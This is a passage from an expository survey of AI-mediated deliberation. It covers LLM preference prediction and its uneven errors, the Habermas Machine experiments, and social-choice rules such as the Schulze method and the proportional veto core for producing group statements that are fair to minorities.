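A predictor that works from written opinions has to use the reasons people give to infer what they want. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) summarises a relevant study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Veri and Gustavo Kreia Umbelino compared 60 language models with 190 people who had taken part in citizens' assemblies and similar events on subjects such as climate change and migration.

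The researchers used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people with similar considerations also have similar policy preferences. A group can score well while disagreeing about policy, as long as the disagreements follow from differences in what its members think is important. From 24 events, the researchers selected the nine in which discussion had significantly improved the group's score. Only four of the 60 models reproduced the human pattern better than chance in more than 60 percent of tests.

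This is a demanding standard, because the human answers came from people who had spent time discussing the subject, at events where the discussion had worked. The models also had a different task from GPT-4o in the abortion survey, where the prompt included a real person's answers and four of their ratings. The study's results are therefore stronger evidence against inventing participants than against predicting one more rating by a real one. Flechtner (2026) found in *The Deliberative Deficit* that telling a model to play a particular person did not restore the way human groups change their reasons and preferences during discussion.

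### Random errors and concentrated errors

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on whose preference it gets wrong. If 55 of 100 people prefer statement A and 45 prefer statement B, a model that predicts each person's choice with 85 percent accuracy and makes random errors will assign A an average of 55 × 0.85 + 45 × 0.15 = 53.5 votes. A's lead shrinks from ten votes to an average of seven, but A still wins the predicted vote about 80 percent of the time.

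Random errors matter less as the group grows, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In a group of five that favours A by three to two, A wins only about 71 percent of the time. With 1,000 people and the same split, A wins more than 99 percent of the time. A system for small groups therefore needs either more accurate individual predictions than one for large groups, or a final vote by the people themselves.

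Now suppose that the model is still right about 85 of the 100 people, but all 15 mistakes concern people who prefer A. These 15 people might share a dialect or a religious view that was rare in the training data. The predicted vote is 40 for A and 60 for B, so the wrong statement wins. With 1,000 people and the same pattern of mistakes, the predicted vote is 400 to 600, so a larger group does not help. Overall accuracy is still 85 percent, so you cannot detect the problem from that figure alone.

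Real predictors make more mistakes about some groups than others. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without one. The gaps remained after the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so adding more conservatives to the data may not be enough to close them. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Over-65s were underrepresented among the 2,110 people whose data trained the Habermas Machine, although it performed equally well with a representative sample of the UK population.

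Combining several models does not reliably correct prediction errors, because the models can share them. Gudiño and colleagues found that the majority prediction of their six models was no better than the predictions of the single models. A single model's predictions for different people can also be too similar. In the Aarau tests, Majumdar and colleagues found that the ballots Llama 3 predicted varied little and favoured a limited set of projects. If the simulated members of a group lean towards the same typical opinion, their errors will not cancel out, and people with unusual views will be misrepresented most.

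Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system should account for how uncertain each prediction is, instead of treating every best guess as a vote. But when the predictions for someone are uncertain, their expected ratings will all move towards the middle of the scale, and under a rule that adds up ratings, that person will have little influence on which statement wins. A ranking would give them full influence but might put the statements in the wrong order. Some aggregation rules can tolerate a limited amount of error, but Tessler and colleagues note that none fully removes bias in the predictions. They also propose asking people a follow-up question when the predictions about them are uncertain.

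## The Habermas Machine: one statement for a small group

Predictions of people's preferences help a group only if it also has candidate statements and a rule for combining the predictions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind system with all three parts. In 2024, several of the same researchers presented the Habermas Machine, which has the same structure but combines the predictions differently.

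### The 2022 system and its welfare function

People in the UK joined groups of four or five and wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. A 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla turned each group's opinions into 16 candidate statements. It had been fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, and the system showed the group the candidate with the highest predicted agreement overall.

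Which candidate is best overall depends on the social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one number for the group. Bakker and colleagues used this family of functions:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

n is the number of people, u₁ to uₙ are their utilities, and α sets how much weight W gives to the people who like a statement least. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which economists call the utilitarian function. When α is 1, the formula is undefined, so W is instead the nth root of the product of the utilities. As α rises further, low utilities count for more, until only the lowest one counts. That extreme is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

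Suppose four members of a five-person group would rate statement A at 7 and the fifth would rate it at 2, while all five would rate statement B at 5.

| | α = 0 (average) | α = 1 | α = 2 | Only the lowest counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Statement B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The average picks A even though one person dislikes it. Somewhere between α = 1 and α = 2 the choice switches to B.

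Bakker and colleagues compared the average, the product (α = 1) and the Rawlsian function, and found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or the agreement of the most dissenting member. They note that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. Every function also picks the same candidate when one of the 16 suits everybody best.

The reward model's training may be another reason. Like the Habermas Machine's reward model, it learned from pairs of statements, so its scores cannot show who likes a statement least, which the Rawlsian function depends on. Bakker and colleagues say they treated scores as comparable between people for simplicity.

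### What the 2022 tests found

More than 70 percent of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was prompted but not fine-tuned. Most of this advantage came from fine-tuning, which raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about half. Choosing among 16 candidates, instead of showing the first one the model wrote, raised the odds by about another eighth.

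In another test, participants rated the system's statements alongside the opinions of the other people in their group. They preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65 percent of the time. This is a weak comparison because nobody had written those opinions to speak for the group. A more telling result is that in 41 percent of the cases where a group started out divided on a question, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

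A model could achieve this by writing sensible, inoffensive text that almost anyone would accept. To check, the researchers sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt without telling the group. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, though they rated the statement's quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on what particular people had written. The test probably understates this dependence, because the whole group was on the same side on about half the questions, so the prompt often included an excluded person's view anyway.

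### A round of the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues describe the following procedure for each question in the 2024 system:

1. Each member of the group has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private.
2. The writing model receives the question and all the opinions, and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
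4. A voting procedure called the Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The researchers call this a simulated election.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rate and rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The writing model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Another simulated election selects the ones to show, and the members rank them.
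8. The members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and most groups covered three questions in an hour. The members never talk to each other or read each other's opinions. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party separately before making a proposal.

Accounts of the system differ on the number of candidates. The 2024 paper gives 16, as does *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement. A later essay by Tessler and colleagues gives 32, but only as an example of how many candidates such a system might draft. According to the explainer, members normally see four statements at a time. With 16 candidates for each, the system therefore drafts 64 at each stage.

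The explainer also describes one group's discussion of compulsory voting. The winning first statement mostly opposed it and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had proposed. After the critiques, the revised statements changed only minor details. Four of the five members ended up opposed to fining people who do not vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

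### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Schulze rule looks at every pair of statements and counts how many people rank one above the other. If one statement beats all the others head to head, it wins. The rest of the rule deals with cycles, in which every statement loses to some other one. Suppose five people rank four statements like this:

| | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
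|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C | D |
| Second choice | B | C | D | A |
| Third choice | C | D | A | B |
| Last choice | D | A | B | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each by four votes to one. But D beats A by three to two, so no statement beats all the others.

To break the cycle, the rule compares chains of wins and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B and C to D consists of three 4–1 wins, so A has a chain of strength 4 to each of the other statements. Only D beats A, and it does so by 3–2, so any chain back to A has a strength of at most 3. A therefore ranks above B, C and D and is the overall winner.

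Switching from ratings to rankings removed the need to assume that the strength of different people's feelings can be compared, an assumption Tessler and colleagues call questionable. According to the LessWrong explainer, the developers wanted a rule that satisfies independence of clones and is hard to manipulate through strategic voting.

Rankings do not protect a minority, however. In the earlier example with ratings of 7, 5 and 2, four people rank statement A above B and one ranks B above A. The Schulze rule picks A, as the average does, however much the fifth person dislikes it. If three members of a group of five share a first choice, it always wins. A stricter standard, the proportional veto core, would let smaller coalitions block options, and the larger the coalition, the more it could block.

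### The experiments

Tessler and colleagues collected their data from UK residents between January and August 2023. The project involved 5,734 participants in total, but this figure combines several experiments with the collection of training data. The 2024 paper says that 2,473 people supplied training data, while the later essay gives 2,110. The individual experiments were much smaller:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared |
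|---|---|---|
| Three main experiments | 1,692 | Versions of the system, initial and revised statements, and people's views before and after |
| Human mediators | 439 | Statements by the system and by a person |
| Opinions only | 372 | Views before and after reading other members' opinions, with no mediator |
| Critiques withheld | 245 | Statements written with and without the critiques |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Views before and after, in a representative sample |

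No group had more than five people giving their opinions.

### Comparison with human mediators

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They picked one person in each group at random to mediate, trained these mediators to write group statements, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members then compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. Neither statement went through a critique stage.

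The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

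The machine's 56 to 44 margin was over amateurs, so we can infer little from it about how the system would compare with a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues attach more importance to speed, since the machine wrote a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and the researchers expected fine-tuning a larger model to give better results.

### The value of the simulated election

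The researchers also tested versions of the system without fine-tuning, without the simulated election, and with neither, to find out which parts mattered. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

This differs from the 2022 study, in which fine-tuning contributed more than selection. The two systems used different rules, and the later reward model learned from more people, so selection may have improved. If the 2024 result holds for newer models, a chatbot that reads everyone's opinions and writes a single compromise omits selection, the most valuable step.

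Selection cannot make up for a poor set of drafts, though. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts represent different views.

### The effect of critiques

In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They may have done so partly because they had just put effort into improving it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements took them into account. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't, even after accounting for length, so the content of the critiques did improve the statements.

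### Changes in people's views

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a group split three to two scores 20.

This measure of agreement rose by about eight points on average across the main experiments. One person moving from the minority to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average change equals one such move in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent.

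In the experiment without a mediator, participants read and rated each other's opinions, and agreement did not change. But the mediator may not need to be an AI. When the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the group's views converged to a similar extent. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible, whoever writes the statement.

People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the smaller side grew in 20 to 26 percent.

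### The weight of minority opinions

The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected minority views. They used a separate language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed each opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Ninety-six percent of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions.

The position of a statement on this line shows how much weight each side received. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the minority had more to criticise in the first statement than the majority, and the revision took those criticisms into account.

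The measurements are approximate. The position of people's written opinions on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. The method also measures only how far a text leans to one side, so a statement could sit at the right point on the line and still leave out the minority's main reason.

### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the final experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, found a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, the sessions included no expert testimony or fact-finding.

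Agreement within groups rose as it had in the main experiments. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
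| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

Shifts like these could come from people's reasoning or from a political bias in the model. The researchers found no significant relationship between how far a group's statements leaned towards "agree" and how far the group moved in that direction. However, the estimate pointed towards a small effect, so the test does not rule out a weak influence from the model.

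### Whether endorsement is the right aim

The developers named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their summary proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, calls this a misunderstanding. In Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wants people to argue with a willingness to agree, but does not expect them to reach agreement. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article and holds that any outcome must stay open to challenge.

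The philosopher Alessandro Volpe thinks that AI can benefit deliberation, but *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) raises doubts about the kind of agreement that a consensus generator produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises the objection as a conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in communicating with each other. If deliberation consists of people giving each other reasons, the fact that everyone endorses a text does not prove that they deliberated.

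The procedure gives critics some grounds for this. Palomo Hernández points out that participants only write opinions and evaluate statements, and do both alone. Nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a similar point in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He adds that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with.

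Tessler and colleagues report that participants surveyed in the 2024 study usually felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. The surveys do not show how participants' attitudes to each other changed. Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and say it is still unknown whether a proposal needs these to win lasting acceptance.

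Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine cannot finish without an agreement, even if the members' positions are irreconcilable. The objection is partly right, because the machine's voting rule, the Schulze rule, picks a winner from any set of rankings, including those of five people who dislike every statement. The members' separate ratings would show this dislike, so an organiser could require a minimum level of endorsement from everyone before calling a statement common ground.

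*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) warns of "illusions of consensus", meaning generic statements that are widely acceptable but only appear to show agreement. Connor's evidence comes mainly from Polis. The head of a Dutch civic association told her that his group had stopped using it because the statements it identified as consensus had no substantive connection to each other. This criticism applies less directly to the Habermas Machine, whose participants read, rate and criticise a single coherent text, but blandness is still a risk. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in groups of five, but warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short statements with little content.

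Tessler and colleagues' main reply to the critics is that the machine only combines opinions into a proposal, which people remain free to criticise or reject. It leaves fact-checking, choosing participants and managing live discussion to other people or systems. They also say that a group statement can set out what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

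This reply makes the word "consensus" less misleading but the endorsement figures harder to interpret. Someone who endorses a statement may agree with its position, or may only think it describes the disagreement fairly. A government that wants to know whether people support a policy needs to distinguish between the two.

Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the values on which the group remains divided. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and no statement would stand until people had approved it. These steps would answer some of the criticisms but give participants more to read and do. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about delegating deliberation to AI representatives, makes the opposite complaint to Palomo Hernández's, arguing that systems like the Habermas Machine already demand too much of people, who must read, write and return as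 the discussion develops.

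## Guarantees that a single statement is fair to minorities

The Habermas Machine's statements gave minority opinions a fair weight on average, but its voting rule, the Schulze rule, does not guarantee this for any particular group. Suppose three members of a group of five rank three statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. The rule picks A, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. Two people get their last choice, even though B is everyone's second choice.

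In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule for finding common ground should protect minorities in every case. They propose using the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

### How the proportional veto core works

The core lets any set of people in the group, called a coalition, block options, and larger coalitions can block more of them. A coalition can block an option if:

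share of options that all its members prefer > 1 − the coalition's share of the group

The core consists of the options that no coalition can block. In the example, only B survives:

| Statement | Who objects | What they all prefer | Share needed to block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two people (40%) | B and C (67%) | More than 60% | Blocked |
| B | Three people (60%) | A (33%) | More than 40% | Not blocked |
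| B | Two people (40%) | C (33%) | More than 60% | Not blocked |
| C | Three people (60%) | A and B (67%) | More than 40% | Blocked |

A smaller minority has less power to block a statement. If four people ranked the statements A, B, C and only one ranked them C, B, A, that one person would need to prefer more than 80 percent of the statements to A in order to block it, but prefers only two of the three. A would be the only statement left unblocked.

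Whether a minority should have this power depends on the decision. In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) describe 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The core contains only b. This result is sensible if the options are meeting times or terms for ending an armed conflict, because option a would leave out nearly half the people. If the options are presidential candidates, however, 60 percent of the public would constantly challenge b. A statement of common ground is more like the peace terms than the presidential election.

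Moulin proved that at least one option from a finite list always survives, but several often do. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if many people rank a few options at random, the core contains half the options on average, so they propose picking one with a rule called veto by consumption. Each option starts as one unit, and everyone uses up their last choice at the same speed, then moves on to the next one up. The last option left wins. In the five-person example, three people use up C and start on B while the other two are still using up A. When A runs out, half of B is left, so B wins.

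### An unlimited supply of statements

A language model can keep writing new statements, so there is no complete list of options to take a share of. Chooi and colleagues instead measure how often a given source, such as a model with a particular prompt, produces each statement. They also add a margin, ε (epsilon), to the condition for blocking:

chance that the source produces a statement all members prefer > 1 − the coalition's share of the group + ε

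The margin is necessary because the exact core can be empty when the supply of statements is unlimited. For example, if everyone prefers each new statement to the one before it, everyone can always block the current statement in favour of the next. With a margin, the surviving statements always make up at least a share ε of what the source produces.

A statement's critical ε is the smallest margin at which it survives, and lower is better. In the five-person example, if the source produces all three statements equally often, the critical ε is 0 for B, 0.07 for A and 0.27 for C.

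### Finding a statement by sampling

Chooi and colleagues' algorithm needs neither a full list of statements nor everyone's rankings:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the source.
2. Pick a person at random and remove the statement they like least.
3. Repeat step 2, picking at random each time, until one statement is left.

With high probability, the remaining statement is in the core with margin ε. The numbers of statements and questions required grow roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many of each. Neither number depends on the size of the population.

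For a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent certainty, the formula in the proof still gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions, and the first person would have to find the worst of all 10,800. People find it easier to compare two statements at a time, but the algorithm would then need about 58 million comparisons. At that scale, the algorithm would have to use predicted preferences, so the guarantee would apply to the predictions rather than to the people.

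No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose half the population prefers statement X, the other half prefers Y, and the source produces one of them slightly more often. The more frequent statement is the better choice under this definition, so an algorithm has to identify it. This is like finding which way a slightly unfair coin is biased, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. A similar argument, using an almost evenly split population, applies to the number of questions.

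Generating a statement in the core is much easier than identifying it. For the same margin and certainty, 30 statements are enough to include at least one from the core. The Habermas Machine's 16 candidates are enough for a margin of about 0.17, but the Schulze rule may not pick one that is in the core.

### How the voting rules compared

To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to simulate 100 people with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They gave each rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winner's critical ε for all 100 people and statements. They tested veto by consumption in place of their own algorithm, since both choose a statement from the core of the sample.

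| Method | Abortion | Range over five other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0108 |

Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. Schulze's average critical ε was at least twice that of veto by consumption on every topic, and usually more than ten times as high, but it was small. On abortion, 75 percent of Schulze's winners had a critical ε below 0.01. The difference was bigger in the worst cases, where the 99th percentile was 0.14 for Schulze and 0.02 for veto by consumption.

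The test probably understates the risk to minorities, because the prompt asked for "bridging" statements, which are meant to find common ground. A poor voting rule could do more harm with more one-sided statements. The voters were also simulated, although the researchers found that the voting rules came out in the same order on real people's rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine's participants.

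### Asking a model to write the compromise directly

Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write a common-ground statement without a vote. On abortion, all four versions of the prompt produced statements with a lower average critical ε than Schulze's winners. On the other five topics, Schulze did better in almost every comparison.

The results changed sharply when the simulated population was all conservative. This table shows the average critical ε for abortion:

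| Method | Mixed population | Progressives only | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Model given 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Model given voters' profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement from outside the sample | 0.0700 | 0.2205 | 0.1360 |

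A critical ε of 0.28 could mean, for example, that half the group all prefer the same 78 percent of the source's statements to the one the model wrote. For conservatives, three of the four prompts did worse than a random statement. The model's default compromise on abortion suited progressives far better than conservatives. Even 20 conservative statements and a full set of rankings did not correct this, whereas veto by consumption worked equally well for all three populations.

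### The dispute over clones

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) explains that the Schulze rule is independent of clones, so adding similar options should not change the result. Chooi and colleagues think this is the wrong aim for finding common ground. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins under Schulze, because the 99 clones count for no more than one. Under the proportional veto core, any group larger than 1 percent of the population can block the insulting statement.

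They also call independence of clones brittle, because it applies only when every voter ranks the similar options next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) supports this in theory. With four or more options, near-clones can change the winner under Schulze, instant-runoff voting and a third clone-independent rule, however close to perfect clones they are. The property held up better in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure-skating scores, where the closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result.

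Because the core is sensitive to clones, whoever chooses the source can take away a minority's protection by producing more versions of the majority's favourite. In the five-person example, suppose the source produces A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The two dissenters now prefer only 50 percent of the output to A, which is too little to block it. The other three prefer A to B, and A's 50 percent share is enough for them to block B. Only A remains in the core, although nobody has changed their ranking.

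Chooi and colleagues accept that the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model fine-tuned for neutrality, or a base model (one not yet trained to be a chatbot), since base models seem to be more politically moderate. The conservative test above is a reason to be careful about treating any model as neutral. They also suggest drawing a random member of the population and having the model write from that person's point of view, which is the method they used in their experiments. This is easier to defend because each group gets a share of the statements proportional to its size, provided that the model represents everyone equally well.

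### A survivor that nobody accepts

Another weakness of the core is that it uses only rankings, so it can contain only statements that nobody finds acceptable. Suppose three people rank four statements. Each of the first three statements is one person's last choice but is acceptable to the other two. Everyone ranks the fourth second to last and finds it unacceptable. One person out of three can block their last choice, so the first three statements are all blocked and only the fourth is in the core.

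Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) generalize this example in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* In their solution, people also mark which options they find acceptable, and nobody can help block an option they approved. Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, compares a coalition's size with the number of people who approve the option instead of with the whole group. An option needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass, and 20 percent of the voters can still rule out up to a quarter of the options.

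The approval-weighted veto core was tested on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which real people had ranked and could mark as unacceptable. In 50 sets, requiring only majority approval let through an answer that a disapproving coalition should have been able to block. In 52 sets, a simpler veto core let through an answer that lacked majority approval. The approval-weighted version let through neither kind of answer.

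In the three-person example, it returns no statement. A system for drafting group statements could report this result as a failure to find common ground, which the Habermas Machine's voting rule cannot do.

### Building fairness into the writing

These rules all choose among finished statements, so they don't control what the model drafts. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while the model is writing. They treat writing as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices where each choice leads to a new situation. Here, the situation is the text so far, and the choice is the next token.

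Each person has a policy, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The researchers obtain it by giving a language model that person's opinion and asking it to write in line with it. A person's utility for a whole statement is the product of these probabilities. In Blair and Larson's example, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power, and the statement begins "We should":

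| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The system looks for the statement with the highest egalitarian welfare, which is the utility of the worst-off person. Here, that statement is the diverse portfolio.

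There are far too many possible statements to check them all. Even with only two choices at each of 50 tokens, there are about a million billion. Blair and Larson therefore use either beam search, which keeps only the few best partial statements at each step, or lookahead search, which tries every continuation a few tokens ahead before choosing the next token. Looking ahead helps avoid vague wording, because a phrase that one person dislikes at first may lead to a qualification that makes it acceptable.

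Blair and Larson acknowledge that these searches do not guarantee a fair statement. The searches also depend on an ordinary language model to propose the tokens they choose from. After the search, a model tidies the wording, but the procedure does not require these edits to follow the fairness rule.

### A stronger guarantee for lotteries

Blair and Larson prove a guarantee for lotteries, in which the system gives each possible statement a probability and draws one at random. Their lottery is in the ex-ante core, meaning that before the draw, no coalition could put its proportional share of the probability on other statements and make at least one member better off without making any member worse off.

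This lottery maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. If three people value only statement X and two value only statement Y, the product is highest when X has a 60 percent chance and Y a 40 percent chance. The two Y supporters could not do better by using their 40 percent share of the probability on their own.

This promise is weaker than it may sound, because if the system draws X, the two Y supporters get a statement they do not value at all. The proportional veto core, by contrast, applies to the statement the group actually receives. A lottery might suit a group that makes many decisions, because luck evens out across them, but it is an odd way to produce a single text meant to express common ground.

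The proof also assumes that the utilities are correct and that the system can list every statement under consideration. Blair and Larson tested the method on a made-up tree with 81 possible sequences. For longer texts, they propose choosing blocks of several tokens at once, which shortens the list. The guarantee then covers only the statements on the shorter list, and they prove there is no limit to how much better the omitted statements could be.

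### The gain over the Habermas Machine

Blair and Larson compared their searches with other methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is under a model. A perplexity of 3 means the model gave each token a probability of about one in three, on average. They scored each statement by its perplexity under the policy of the person it suited least, so lower scores are better.

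| Method | Worst-off person's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead search | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The rebuilt version is the fairer comparison, since the original statements came from a different model, Chinchilla. The test still favours the searches, because they look for text with low perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that scores the results.

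Blair and Larson (2025), a longer version of the paper, includes a harder test. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements for five other questions, and Gemma, Llama and GPT-4.1 each scored them. GPT-4.1 also ranked six methods from each person's point of view. The last column gives the average of each method's worst rank from any person's point of view.

| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
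|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Rebuilt Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Most of the advantage disappeared when a different model, GPT-4.1, ranked the statements. Beam search was then only slightly ahead of the Habermas Machine, and lookahead search was behind it. The best method on all three measures was to write 50 complete drafts and keep the one that best suited the worst-off person. Choosing among many drafts therefore worked better than controlling each token, at least with these small models. Widening the beam from four partial statements to eight gave worse results on every measure, probably because the score of an unfinished sentence is a poor guide to the finished one.

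### Probabilities and preferences

The approach assumes that if a model would probably write a text for someone, that person would like it. Blair and Larson checked this with data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. They found that the correlation between the model's probabilities and people's ratings rose as the model was given more of each opinion, but they call it "somewhat low" even with the full opinion.

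In another check, a model was told that it was morning for the user, and its probabilities shifted at the word where "pancakes" replaced "spaghetti". So the policies respond to information about a person at the relevant word. But a probability also depends on how common a phrase is, so an unusual sentence may get a low probability even if people strongly agree with it.

Comparing people is also difficult. If a model imitates one person's views or way of writing poorly, every statement may have a low probability under that person's policy. The search will then favour them as the worst-off, even if they are fairly content. Someone whose opinion resembles common text may look satisfied when they are not.

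In a test with 41 people's ideas for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search had by far the lowest perplexity, 3.29, compared with 14.08 for the rebuilt Habermas Machine. Its statement called for affordable housing, better roads and public transport, mental health services and a welcoming community. The Habermas Machine's statement was more specific and included traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights and support for refugees. This was a single run, but it is consistent with the concern that maximising probability favours generic requests over the specific ones these residents made.

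## Slates of statements that represent a divided group

When a question deeply divides a group, a slate of statements avoids the vagueness of a single compromise by giving each view its own statement, even if the statements contradict each other. Someone still has to decide which views to include and how many statements each one gets.

Social choice theorists treat choosing a slate as a committee election in which the candidates are statements. Fish and colleagues allow any possible short text as a candidate, not only the comments that participants submitted.

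### A proof and a measurement

Fish and colleagues use the name generative social choice for their approach of proving a guarantee for perfect answers, then measuring how close a model comes to them. Their procedure learns about people and statements only through two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), returns the utility that person i gets from statement α.
- A generative query, GEN(S, r), returns the statement, out of all possible ones, whose r-th highest utility within a set of people S is greatest.

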